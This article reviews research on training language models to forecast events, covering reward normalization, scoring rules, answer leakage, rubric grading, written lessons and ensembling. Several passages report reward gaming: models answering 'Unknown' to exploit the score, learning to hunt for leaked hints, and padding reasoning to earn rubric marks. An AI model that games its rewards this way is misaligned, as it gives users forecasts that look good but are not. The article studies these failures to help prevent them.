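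Suppose the forecasts are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and 30% of such events happen. If the event doesn't happen, the rewards range from −0.16 to −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.057. If it does happen, they range from −0.81 to −0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.168. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore reduces the model's learning roughly three times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't.

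| Forecast | Average advantage | Average advantage after dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.025 | +0.38 |
| 20% | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 30% | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 40% | +0.005 | −0.66 |

Without the division, the correct forecast of 30% does best. With it, 10% does best and 30% gets a slight penalty. Ye and colleagues derived the probability that the training aims at in place of the true probability *q*. For a yes/no question and a large group of forecasts, it is approximately

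$$\tilde q = \frac{q/\sigma_{\text{yes}}}{q/\sigma_{\text{yes}} + (1-q)/\sigma_{\text{no}}}$$

where the two σ's are the standard deviations of the rewards under each outcome. In this example it comes to 13%.

The target also moves as the model does. When the sampled forecasts lie close together around some value *p*, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{odds of the target} = \text{odds of } q \times \text{odds of } p$$

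Even if the model starts at the correct 30%, the target is only about 16% (odds of 0.43 × 0.43 = 0.18). Once the forecasts reach 16%, the target is 7%, and it keeps falling towards zero. For events that happen more than half the time, forecasts drift towards 100% in the same way.

The leaderboards in human forecasting tournaments may have encouraged overconfidence in a similar way. A proper score deters overconfidence by heavily penalizing the occasional bold forecast that turns out wrong, but dividing by the spread reduces that penalty.

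*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports this drift in a toy model that learned to pick a probability for each of 20 kinds of question. With the division, the model gave the lowest available probability to every kind whose true rate was below 50% and the highest to every kind above 50%. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Accuracy was 75% either way, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

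They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on data from real biological experiments to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. Calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. The researchers kept training the version with the division long after its validation score had started to fall, to see where it would end up, so stopping early would have harmed calibration less.

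The same thing happens with news questions. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from Polymarket. With the division, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For instance, it gave a probability of zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference with Emmanuel Macron. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. The researchers made such text less common by penalizing it.

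Ye and colleagues ran the comparison on questions with several possible outcomes (their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, and lower is better):

| | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Trained with the log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse than no training. In the Brier runs, about half of the gap between training with and without the division comes from unusable answers, which counted as the worst possible forecast. Of 3,188 answers, 121 were unusable with the division and 3 without it. In the log runs, unusable answers were rare either way, and the gap was just as large. Among usable forecasts, the division mainly worsened calibration, and accuracy did not differ significantly.

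Ye and colleagues also point out that with several outcomes, the distortion can flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes instead of causing overconfidence, depending on how the rewards vary. In their own runs, it made the model too confident.

### How much do forecasts improve?

In the Polymarket experiment, Turtel and colleagues got their best result with a related algorithm that doesn't divide by the spread. They trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 machine-written ones, and combined seven forecasts for each of 1,265 test questions. The Brier score improved from 0.215 to 0.190. This was slightly better than the 0.202 scored by OpenAI's o1, a much larger model and a leading one at the time. Polymarket's own prices scored much better, at 0.151.

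Prediction markets have only a limited supply of questions. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, therefore had software write yes/no questions from news articles. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later articles to determine what had happened. It never saw the forecasts, so its mistakes added noise to the rewards but gave the trained model no way to win it over with a persuasive argument. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 of these questions, using the log score as the reward:

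| Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| 500 written by software | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.173 | 0.060 |

The trained model beat an untrained model seven times its size on both sets. Taking the median of seven untrained forecasts helped little on one set and slightly hurt on the other, so the improvement didn't come just from averaging out random variation.

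These gains look large partly because the starting point was poor. Always answering 50% would have given a Brier score of 0.25, and the untrained model barely beat that. Its log score was worse than that of a constant 50% on both sets (−0.721 and −0.717, against −0.693). Part of what it learned must have been to stop making confident mistakes.

*Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports a newer experiment in which a small open model with a search tool was trained on about 2,100 questions. On 104 questions that the market had priced between 30% and 70%, it scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 (lower is better). A difference of 0.002 on so few questions means little, and both models did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The evidence for improved calibration is stronger. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it fell by 30 to 40% in all of the study's variants, including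 one where the model could see the market price and one without search.

### Does it matter which scoring rule provides the reward?

Every strictly proper scoring rule gives its best average reward to an honest forecast, so in principle any of them should work. In practice, training is short, and the rules differ in which mistakes they penalize most. For instance, the log score penalizes extreme forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily than the Brier score does.

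In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel and colleagues, this time with Satopää and Tetlock, compared five proper scoring rules. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 news questions with each rule as the reward, kept everything else the same, and tested each version on the 965 questions mentioned earlier. Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score, which behaves much like the Brier score, and two "beta" scores. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) on errors near 50%.

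The last three columns show improvements calculated with the bias, information and noise model, as a percentage of the untrained model's expected Brier score. AUROC here is how often an event that happened had a higher forecast than one that didn't.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | – | – | – |
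| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Training with any of the five rewards improved the Brier score. Always stating the base rate scores 0.204. The untrained model beat that by 0.018, and training with the Brier or log reward roughly doubled the margin. Calibration error fell by about half with the Brier reward and by more with the log reward. The Beta(8,8) reward barely improved calibration, which makes sense because it gives nearly the same score to a 5% forecast and a 15% one.

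These profiles look quite different from those of the Good Judgment Project's volunteers, whose training course mainly reduced noise. With the Brier and log rewards, about 60% of the models' gain came from reduced bias, which here means that their forecasts were no longer too high on average. Only 27% of the training questions had resolved as "yes", and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one, so a good part of what they learned was in effect this base rate.

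That is a useful lesson, and the human course put it first. But this base rate reflects one way of writing questions, and the test questions came from the same software and had nearly the same rate. On a set where half the events happen, lowering forecasts in the same way could make them less accurate. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that the results may depend on the base rate.

Each of the five versions came from a single training run, so luck could explain some of the differences between them. When the researchers repeated the Brier and log versions three times each, the Brier version lost its advantage on AUROC, and both averaged 0.740. The log version was still better calibrated on average (0.043 against 0.066), though its worst run was no better than the Brier version's typical one. The Brier reward still improved forecasts by adding information, and the log reward by reducing noise.

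One possible reason is that the Brier-trained model wrote more before answering, an average of 1,089 tokens compared with 454. Beta(8,8), the other reward with a large gain in information, led to the longest answers. The study wasn't set up to test whether the extra reasoning caused the gain.

Three of the five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose proprietary software generated the questions. Researchers from the company also led the Polymarket and *Future-as-Label* experiments. The company stands to gain if the method looks good, but other groups have reported similar improvements in calibration.

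### Better research or better judgement?

An agent that searches for its own evidence can improve by finding better articles or by drawing better conclusions from them. To separate these two effects for AlphaBet, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the agent retrieved before and after training, then had several models forecast from each collection without tools.

When both models were given the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. Every model, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better with articles the trained agent had found, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. So most of the benefit of training came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

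When the models saw only the question, without any articles, the trained one still did 0.035 better, more than half of its advantage with articles. Training seems to have improved its defaults, such as how much probability to give a favourite when it has little information. This fits the finding that much of GPT-OSS-120B's gain came from correcting its average forecast.

### Fifty thousand questions from the news

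Yes/no questions are an inefficient way to train a model, because one that guesses at random is still right half the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained their model, OpenForecaster, mainly on questions that require a name or a place, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's new prime minister by July 17, 2025.

They started from 248,321 articles published by five news outlets between June 2023 and April 2025. A language model wrote up to three questions per article, and another checked and edited them:

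| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Write questions | 744,963 |
| Drop questions that the article doesn't clearly settle | 295,274 |
| Keep the best one from each article | 157,260 |
| Remove hints that reveal the answer | 150,500 |
| Drop numerical and other unsuitable answers | 62,279 |
| Keep events from 2024 onwards | 52,183 |

The training set cost about $2,200 to produce. When the researchers gave a model the source article with each question, it found the listed answer 95% of the time, so the answers were mostly sound.

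For each question, the model gives one answer and the probability *q* that it is correct. Chandak and colleagues adapted the Brier score so that a correct answer scores 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one scores −*q*². An answer given with zero confidence scores zero either way. They compared three rewards.

Rewarding only correct answers left the model badly calibrated. Its stated probability had no effect on the reward, and its average Brier score fell below zero, so it would have scored better by stating zero confidence in every answer.

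Rewarding only the Brier score fixed this but created a new problem. In about 40% of its answers, the model wrote "Unknown" with a confidence near zero. The arithmetic shows why. If a guess has a chance *c* of being right, the best confidence to state is *c*, and the average reward is then

$$2c \cdot c - c^2 = c^2$$

A guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.0025 on average, and one with a 10% chance scores 0.01. Reasoning long enough to double the chance from 5% to 10% therefore adds only 0.0075 points, so the scoring creates little incentive for the model to put effort into difficult questions.

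The third reward added one point for a correct answer, which made the average reward *c* + *c*². Going from a 5% chance of being correct to a 10% chance raises that average by 0.0575, nearly eight times as much as without the bonus. The bonus doesn't depend on *q*, so stating the true chance still gives the highest average reward. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, accuracy rose, and the Brier score was as good as before.

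"Probably Svyrydenko, 10%" is just as honest an answer as "Unknown" and more useful, as long as the reader sees the 10%. "Unknown" is arguably humbler, but it leaves out whatever the model knows.

The final model had 8 billion parameters and beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on the adapted Brier score on 302 new questions from May to August 2025. It was also better calibrated on several benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. Training only on open-ended questions did not improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus, and training only on yes/no questions barely helped with open-ended ones. The final training set therefore included 2,000 yes/no questions.

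OpenForecaster learned from articles that the researchers had already selected, which may limit what it learns. Ye and colleagues applied the same recipe to AlphaBet's base model and then let it search for itself. After training, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4. Its Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one test but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other. The worse score is partly an artefact of the test, which scores a probability for every option, while this model gives only one. Still, training that never requires a model to look for evidence does not reward it for learning how much to look for.

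### When the answer leaks

Training on scored forecasts assumes that the outcome stays hidden until the model has made its forecast. If the outcome leaks, training rewards the model for being certain when an honest forecaster would have been unsure. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish leaks through the material given to the model from leaks through its original training text.

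Training questions can reveal their own answers. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues selected did so, even though their instructions forbade it. When they trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, its forecasts on questions without hints got worse, probably because it had learned to look for hints. Training helped once they removed the hints from the training questions.

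Other leaks are harder to spot. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in 2021 asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She died in 2022, so a researcher in 2025 might use this as a settled question. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the researcher is working in 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no" without knowing anything about her health. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had flaws of this kind.

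Questions written from news reports have a related problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. In one such dataset, Paleka and colleagues found a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would think to ask in advance. Even the question about Ukraine's prime minister presupposes that parliament will confirm someone. A model trained on such questions gets little practice with planned events that don't happen.

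Search engines also leak information from after the cutoff date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020 and got pages about US politics, although the date only acquired that meaning in 2021. Some pages also carry the wrong date or include later updates. Chandak and colleagues therefore used a fixed archive of news and allowed only articles published at least a month before each question was settled.

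Researchers also can't easily tell what a model has already read. Companies' stated cut-off dates are only approximate, so Paleka and colleagues recommend treating a model's release date as the only safe limit. *Future-as-Label* doesn't meet that standard, because its test forecasts begin in February 2025 and Qwen3 came out in April 2025 without an official cut-off date. However, Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3 usually treats events in 2024 as the future, and the untrained model's poor scores also suggest that it remembered few of the outcomes. A serious leak therefore seems unlikely but remains possible.

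Training adds a further risk, because the answer to one question can reveal the answer to another about the same period. A model that has learned who won an election has an unfair advantage on an earlier question about the primaries. Turtel and colleagues therefore showed the model the Polymarket questions in date order, and only once each. They report that repeating questions led to severe overfitting, as the model in effect learned the future. Chandak and colleagues, however, went through their questions five times and found no notable difference between date order and random order. One untested explanation is that their questions have many possible answers and each comes from a different article, which may make one outcome less informative about the next.

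Testing a model on later questions than it was trained on doesn't fully separate forecasting skill from knowledge of recent events. A model trained on events up to January has more recent information than the untrained model it is compared with, so some of its advantage on February questions may come from that information rather than from better forecasting. Giving both models recent news reduces this problem but may not remove it.

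The surest protection is to train on events that haven't happened yet. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's forecasts and reasoning, and assigns rewards once the outcomes are known. The paper reports that forecasts improved over time. The drawback is that a forecast about an event three months away earns its reward three months later, when training on other questions has already changed the model that made it.

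## Can a model learn from reviewing its reasoning after the outcome is known?

Training on scored forecasts reinforces whatever reasoning happened to come before a forecast that scored well. The Good Judgment Project also taught its volunteers to hold post-mortems, in which they reviewed what they had got right or wrong once they knew the outcome. Researchers have tried several ways of having models do the same, with mixed results.

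### What a score leaves out

Suppose that in May, a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a parliament will pass its budget by the end of June. The parliament has met that deadline in 16 of the past 20 years, and nothing about this year looks unusual. Then a minister resigns over an unrelated scandal, the talks stall, and the parliament misses the deadline. Her Brier score is 0.64, but it would have been 0.04 if the budget had passed on time.

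The score measures how far off she was, but she can't tell from it whether she made a mistake, because a sound 80% forecast fails one time in five. In a post-mortem, she should judge whether 80% was reasonable given what she could have known in May. Hindsight bias makes this hard, because people who know the outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. Looking back, she will easily find articles about friction in the cabinet, but she may forget that similar articles appeared in years when the budget passed on time.

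Learning the wrong lesson can make her next forecast worse. If the true chance next year is 80% again and she lowers her forecast to 40%, her expected Brier score doubles from 0.16 to 0.32. Good luck can also hide overconfidence. Someone who says 99% every year will get a nearly perfect score in four years out of five and see nothing to review.

### Judging people by results or by method

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested whether forecasters do better when others judge their results or their methods. In the tournament's fourth year, they randomly assigned more than a thousand people, all of whom had taken the CHAMPS KNOW course, to three groups.

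The first group was told that only accuracy mattered and received a Brier score whenever one of its members' questions resolved, about three times a month. The second group received a monthly score for method, out of 100. Half of the score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often, linking to sources and clicking on news stories. The other half came from trained raters, who judged how useful the forecasters' explanations were and how well they applied the course, without seeing the forecasts. This group learned how its questions turned out but got no Brier scores until the season ended. The third group received both scores, with equal weight.

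| Judged on | Brier score of the group's average forecast (0 to 2) | How often an explanation changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The difference was smaller between individuals than between group averages. People judged on results were about as accurate as people judged on method on early questions, and more accurate on later ones. This suggests that people learned something from their scores over the season.

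People judged on method wrote more persuasive explanations, but these weren't more helpful to the readers they persuaded. Readers who changed their forecasts improved them about 85% of the time, however the writer was judged. Raters also found the explanations by people judged on method more useful, largely because they were longer and cited more of the course's principles.

The experiment was an imperfect test of post-mortems because clicking on news stories is a poor measure of sound reasoning, method scores arrived less often than Brier scores, and raters read the explanations before anyone knew the outcome. But it does show that people can work harder at what a method score measures without forecasting better.

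### Training on the reasoning that did best

A model can learn from its successes by writing many explanations and training on the ones that led to a right answer. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a survey, describes an early version called the Self-Taught Reasoner. The method makes sense for problems with definite answers, where a right answer is decent evidence of sound reasoning, but a single successful forecast is much weaker evidence.

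Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to forecasting in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. They had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 write 73,632 forecasts with explanations and looked for those that beat the human crowd's forecast on the same question. This filter is biased toward bold forecasts. If the crowd says 70% and the event happens, every forecast above 70% beats the crowd's, and 100% beats it by the most. The researchers therefore discarded forecasts more than 15 points from the crowd's and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's, so 85% would become 77.5%.

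That left 13,253 explanations, and they fine-tuned GPT-4 on the 6,000 most recent. On 914 later questions, their system scored 0.179 with the fine-tuned model and 0.186 without it, while the crowd scored 0.149. The system showed no sign of overconfidence. But the training examples included a number partly taken from the crowd, so the model may have learned to forecast like the crowd as much as to reason better.

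Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, did without the crowd. Two models with 14 billion parameters, Phi-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, each wrote two explained forecasts for thousands of Polymarket questions. The forecast closer to the outcome won. The researchers then used Direct Preference Optimization, a training method that makes the winning text in each pair more likely and the losing text less likely. For comparison, they trained other copies with winners picked at random. These are the Brier scores on 2,300 later questions:

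| | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1 (14B) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.221 | 0.212 |
| Trained with random winners | 0.214 | 0.212 |
| Trained with winners picked by outcome | 0.200 | 0.197 |

The trained models did about as well as the much larger GPT-4o, which scored 0.196. The random version shows that the gain didn't come just from seeing more news articles during training.

Training also made the models' forecasts more extreme. The share of Phi-4's forecasts within about 22 percentage points of the outcome rose from 21% to 36%, and the share that missed by more than about 71 points rose from 7.3% to 8.9%.

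The ranking encourages overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and the model's two forecasts are 60% and 80%. The 80% forecast is closer whenever the event happens, so it ranks higher six times in ten, even though its expected Brier score is worse (0.28 against 0.24). A forecast of 100% would rank higher than the 60% forecast just as often. Turtel and colleagues point out that the Brier score discourages overconfidence by squaring the error, but squaring doesn't change which of two forecasts is closer, so a ranking that ignores the size of the error loses the main penalty for overconfidence.

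The Brier scores improved anyway, perhaps because the untrained models were underconfident. The models may also have learned a base rate. If most of the training questions resolved as "no", the lower forecast usually won. The comparison with random winners wouldn't rule out this explanation.

### Grading the reasoning without the outcome

The belief-state agent that Chai and colleagues built in 2026 learned from a grader that never saw the outcome. The grader, another language model called GLM-5.2, marked each stage of the agent's research against a rubric with five parts:

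- **Search:** whether the agent looked for information that could change the forecast, and stopped when more would add little.
- **Evidence:** whether the sources were reliable and relevant.
- **Inference:** whether the agent separated facts from assumptions and considered competing scenarios.
- **Probability:** whether the number had a defensible basis and changed only when the evidence justified it.
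- **History:** whether the agent's written summary preserved the evidence and the doubts accurately.

Each part has three criteria worth up to two points each, and the reward is the fraction of the 30 possible points earned, so a stage with 22 points gets 0.73. A serious fault, such as inventing a fact or forecasting for the wrong date, makes the reward −1 regardless of the other scores.

Because the grader doesn't know the outcome, hindsight can't bias it, and training doesn't have to wait for events to happen. The results below are Brier scores on 229 ForecastBench questions and 126 Polymarket questions. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO.

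| | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search agent, untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Ordinary search agent, rubric and PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Ordinary search agent, rubric and GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Belief-state agent, before rubric training | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Belief-state agent, rubric and PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Belief-state agent, rubric and GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |

With PPO, the rubric helped the belief-state agent a lot on ForecastBench but made the ordinary agent worse on Polymarket. With GRPO, the ordinary agent gained more than the belief-state agent. The pattern is erratic, and with so few questions, luck could explain a good part of it. The ordinary agent also received only one reward for its whole search instead of one per stage.

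The best version didn't seem overconfident on the Polymarket questions. It was more than 90% confident in 26 of its forecasts, and all 26 were right. But every trained version in the comparison used the rubric, so the results don't show whether it teaches more than a Brier score would.

Chai and colleagues justify the rubric partly with a check of 150 agent transcripts on 30 questions. Agents picked the right side about as often when their reasoning had clear errors as when it didn't, and the researchers take this as evidence that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. It could also mean that the errors a reader notices matter little for accuracy, in which case penalizing them would teach a forecaster little. Thirty questions are too few to tell which explanation is right, and whether an agent picked the right side doesn't show how good its probabilities were.

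They also prove that rewarding each stage according to a rubric gives a less noisy signal than rewarding the final outcome, while teaching the same thing on average. The proof assumes that the rubric score matches the forecast's expected reward, but whether it does is in doubt.

### Written lessons from past forecasts

An agent can also learn without retraining by writing down lessons and reading them before later forecasts. The agents that Goel and colleagues tested relied too heavily on such notes. Two other studies tested more careful systems on later questions.

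In *ForecastCompass*, Chang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of memory on weekly questions from FutureX and Prophet Arena, another live forecasting test. In the plain version, the agent writes a short reflection after each question resolves and sees relevant reflections when it forecasts later questions.

In ForecastCompass, the agent re-analyses each resolved question using evidence published afterwards and compares that analysis with its original reasoning. It then pools these comparisons across questions of the same type to revise a guide to which factors matter and how confident to be. For app-store rankings, for example, the guide would include an instruction to check how an app's rank has moved recently, whereas a plain reflection might record that the app is popular and has good reviews.

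These are the Brier scores for GPT-5-mini, on the 0-to-2 scale:

| | Prophet Arena, four weeks | FutureX, four weeks | FutureX, next six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.150 | 0.241 | 0.227 |
| Plain reflections | 0.150 | 0.203 | 0.220 |
| Guide written once, never revised | 0.083 | 0.203 | – |
| Guide revised every week | 0.075 | 0.187 | 0.196 |

Plain reflections made no statistically significant difference on either test. The revised guide produced a statistically significant improvement on both, though only narrowly on FutureX, where the 95% interval for the improvement ran from 0.002 to 0.044. Most of the gain came from the first version of the guide rather than the weekly revisions.

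Further evidence suggests that hindsight caused problems. After the questions from the last six weeks had resolved, GPT-5-mini analysed them with access to later evidence. Its probabilities still scored only 0.204, worse than the agent with the guide scored in advance. Chang, Du and colleagues suggest that hindsight can make such reviews overconfident, and lessons from a faulty review are unlikely to be reliable.

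The other result came from varying how many times the agent revised the guide using the same FutureX questions. Going from two rounds to four improved its score on those questions from 0.217 to 0.190 but worsened its score the following week from 0.221 to 0.308. That was only slightly better than the 0.310 it scored that week with no memory at all.

*Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests its lessons before relying on them. After a bad forecast, the agent writes a lesson, uses it to retry the same question, and keeps it only if the Brier score improves by at least 0.05. This test is weak because a lesson written after the outcome is known can pass by hinting at the answer. The system also runs a better test on later questions, where the agent forecasts both with and without its lessons and gives more weight to those that help.

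Over ten weeks of Prophet Arena questions, the system improved GPT-4.1-mini's Brier score by 21%, but three other models improved by only 3 to 4.5%. On FutureX, results for four models ranged from 4.4% better to 1.3% worse. Written lessons can help, but the size of the gain has so far depended on the model and the set of questions.

### Luck and polish

Choosing explanations by outcome risks rewarding lucky reasoning. Luck averages out over many questions when the reward is a proper score. In the earlier example with a 60% event, the Brier score would reliably favour the 60% forecast over the 80% one after about 100 similar questions. But more questions don't fix a ranking that only records which forecast was closer, because the 80% forecast would still be closer six times in ten. Halawi and colleagues address this problem directly by limiting how far a forecast can be from the crowd's, which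 requires a crowd forecast.

Rubrics have the opposite weakness, because they can reward text that merely looks careful. After rubric training, the reasoning of Chai and colleagues' agents grew from an average of 32,700 tokens per question to 38,000 with PPO and 41,200 with GRPO. The GRPO version wrote more than the PPO version but had worse Brier scores. Longer reasoning isn't necessarily padding, but the human raters in the tournament also preferred longer explanations.

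A rubric's designers can check it by testing whether forecasters whose explanations get higher marks also have better Brier scores. In the tournament they did, but the correlation was only 0.27, so the ratings accounted for about 7% of the variance in accuracy between forecasters. For a model, designers would need to repeat the check during training, because the model can learn to write explanations that earn higher marks without forecasting more accurately, which would weaken the correlation.

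Feedback can also cover both results and method. Individual forecasters judged on both were about as accurate as those judged on results alone, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as those of forecasters judged on method alone.

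## Do ensembles and statistical correction make up for what the model lacks?

Training and post-mortems are meant to improve the forecaster, but the Good Judgment Project also improved the forecasts themselves by combining many people's probabilities and adjusting the result. Developers of AI forecasting systems have borrowed both steps, which remove a good deal of random error and sometimes fix poor calibration. Most of the accuracy still comes from the model and from what it finds by searching.

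### How the tournaments combined forecasts

The simplest method is to take the average. Suppose three people give an event 40%, 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.187 on average. The average forecast of 60% scores 0.16. The average forecast always does at least this well, because for any set of forecasts

$$\text{average Brier score} = \text{Brier score of the average} + \text{variance of the forecasts}$$

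Averaging removes the variance, but it can't remove a mistake that everyone shares.

The project also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records. If the person who said 80% had the best record and counted double, the weighted average would be 65%.

The last step, extremizing, pushes the average away from 50%. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that raises their forecast to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds and get (7/3)³ = 12.7, or 93%. The average is therefore too cautious for the group, even though each person is right to stop at 70%. If all three had instead drawn their evidence from the same article, 70% would be correct.

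Psychologists including Mellers and Tetlock published a formula for this in 2014. It averages the log-odds of the *n* forecasts and multiplies the result by a number *d*:

$$\ln(\text{pooled odds}) = d \times \frac{\ln(\text{odds}_1) + \dots + \ln(\text{odds}_n)}{n}$$

In the example, *d* = 1 gives 70%, which is right if all the evidence is shared, and *d* = 3 gives 93%, which is right if none is. A common compromise, *d* = √3 (about 1.73), gives 81%.

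The formula works less well when people start from a base rate far from 50%. Suppose the three start at 20% and each finds separate evidence that raises their forecast to 30%. Someone with all the evidence would forecast 56%. With *d* at √3, the formula gives 19%, because it moves forecasts away from 50% instead of away from the base rate.

### Ten runs and a supervisor

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, mainly on OpenAI's o3. Ten agents research each question separately. A supervisor agent then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs more searches to settle them, for instance by looking up a disputed base rate. The supervisor's forecast replaces the average of the ten only if the supervisor reports high confidence in the change.

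The last step is Platt scaling, which stretches or shrinks the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Forecasts move away from 50% if *a* is above 1 and towards 50% if *a* is below 1. The value of *b* raises or lowers all of them. Developers usually fit both numbers to questions that have already resolved. Alur and colleagues instead set *a* to √3 and *b* to zero in advance, to avoid tailoring the correction to their test.

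These are the Brier scores on 498 ForecastBench questions:

| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Search, one run | 0.1182 |
| Search, average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Search, ten runs and supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Complete system, with Platt scaling | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 0.1110 |

Pooling ten runs produced a gain of 0.0042, which, by the formula for averaging, means that forecasts on the same question typically varied by about 6.5 percentage points. To a reader, that variation was pure noise. In a separate test, most of the improvement came from the first five runs.

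The value of the supervisor is less certain. A version that only read the ten forecasts, without searching, scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. With search, the supervisor slightly beat the average, but the paper reports the same score, 0.1076, for the complete system and for the plain average with Platt scaling. If both figures are right, the supervisor added nothing once Platt scaling was applied. On the team's harder test, drawn from busy prediction markets, the system scored slightly worse with the supervisor (0.1258) than without it (0.1242). Murphy tried a similar supervisor in his own system and found it worse than averaging.

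Alur and colleagues push the forecasts toward 0% or 100% because they think language models hedge, probably as a result of training on human ratings. One of their two examples does look like hedging. In it, o3 considered whether César Cielo would still hold a swimming world record a month later. It calculated a chance of more than 99% for any given week, then wrote 97% to allow for unknowns.

In the other, o3 gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month, and it did. The forecast was sensible because the model had found that the index rises in about 61% of months. Platt scaling raises the forecast to 67%, which improves the expected Brier score only if such events happen more than about 63% of the time. The correction helped on average across the 498 questions, but it makes some good forecasts worse.

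Superforecasters' median forecasts needed almost the same amount of stretching and scored best with *a* at 1.72, although the AI system still came out slightly ahead. The median pools several people's partial evidence, so some of the AI system's apparent underconfidence may likewise come from averaging ten runs rather than from hedging by the model.

### A separate correction for each source

Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, the agent with a written belief state, averages the log-odds from five runs. It can then multiply the average by a number between 0 and 1 to pull the forecast towards 50% when the runs disagree, which is the opposite of extremizing. On ForecastBench, the best multiplier was exactly 1, which leaves the average unchanged. Some pull towards 50% did help on 113 Metaculus questions where the model had no crowd forecast to guide it.

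The correction step also has to deal with ForecastBench's mix of sources. Almost none of the questions about whether a vaccine will exist by some date resolve as "yes", compared with 99% of those about whether swimming records will stand and 58% of those about share prices. Applying a single correction to all of them can make good forecasts worse. With *a* at 0.8, for example, a well-judged 1% forecast about a vaccine becomes 2.5%.

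Murphy therefore adds an offset for each source *s*:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b + \delta_s$$

In the vaccine example, an offset of −0.9 brings the forecast back to 1%. The fitting procedure penalizes large offsets, so a source with few resolved questions gets almost the same correction as the rest, while a source with a clear record of its own gets a different correction. The system also gives the model each source's base rate as a starting point.

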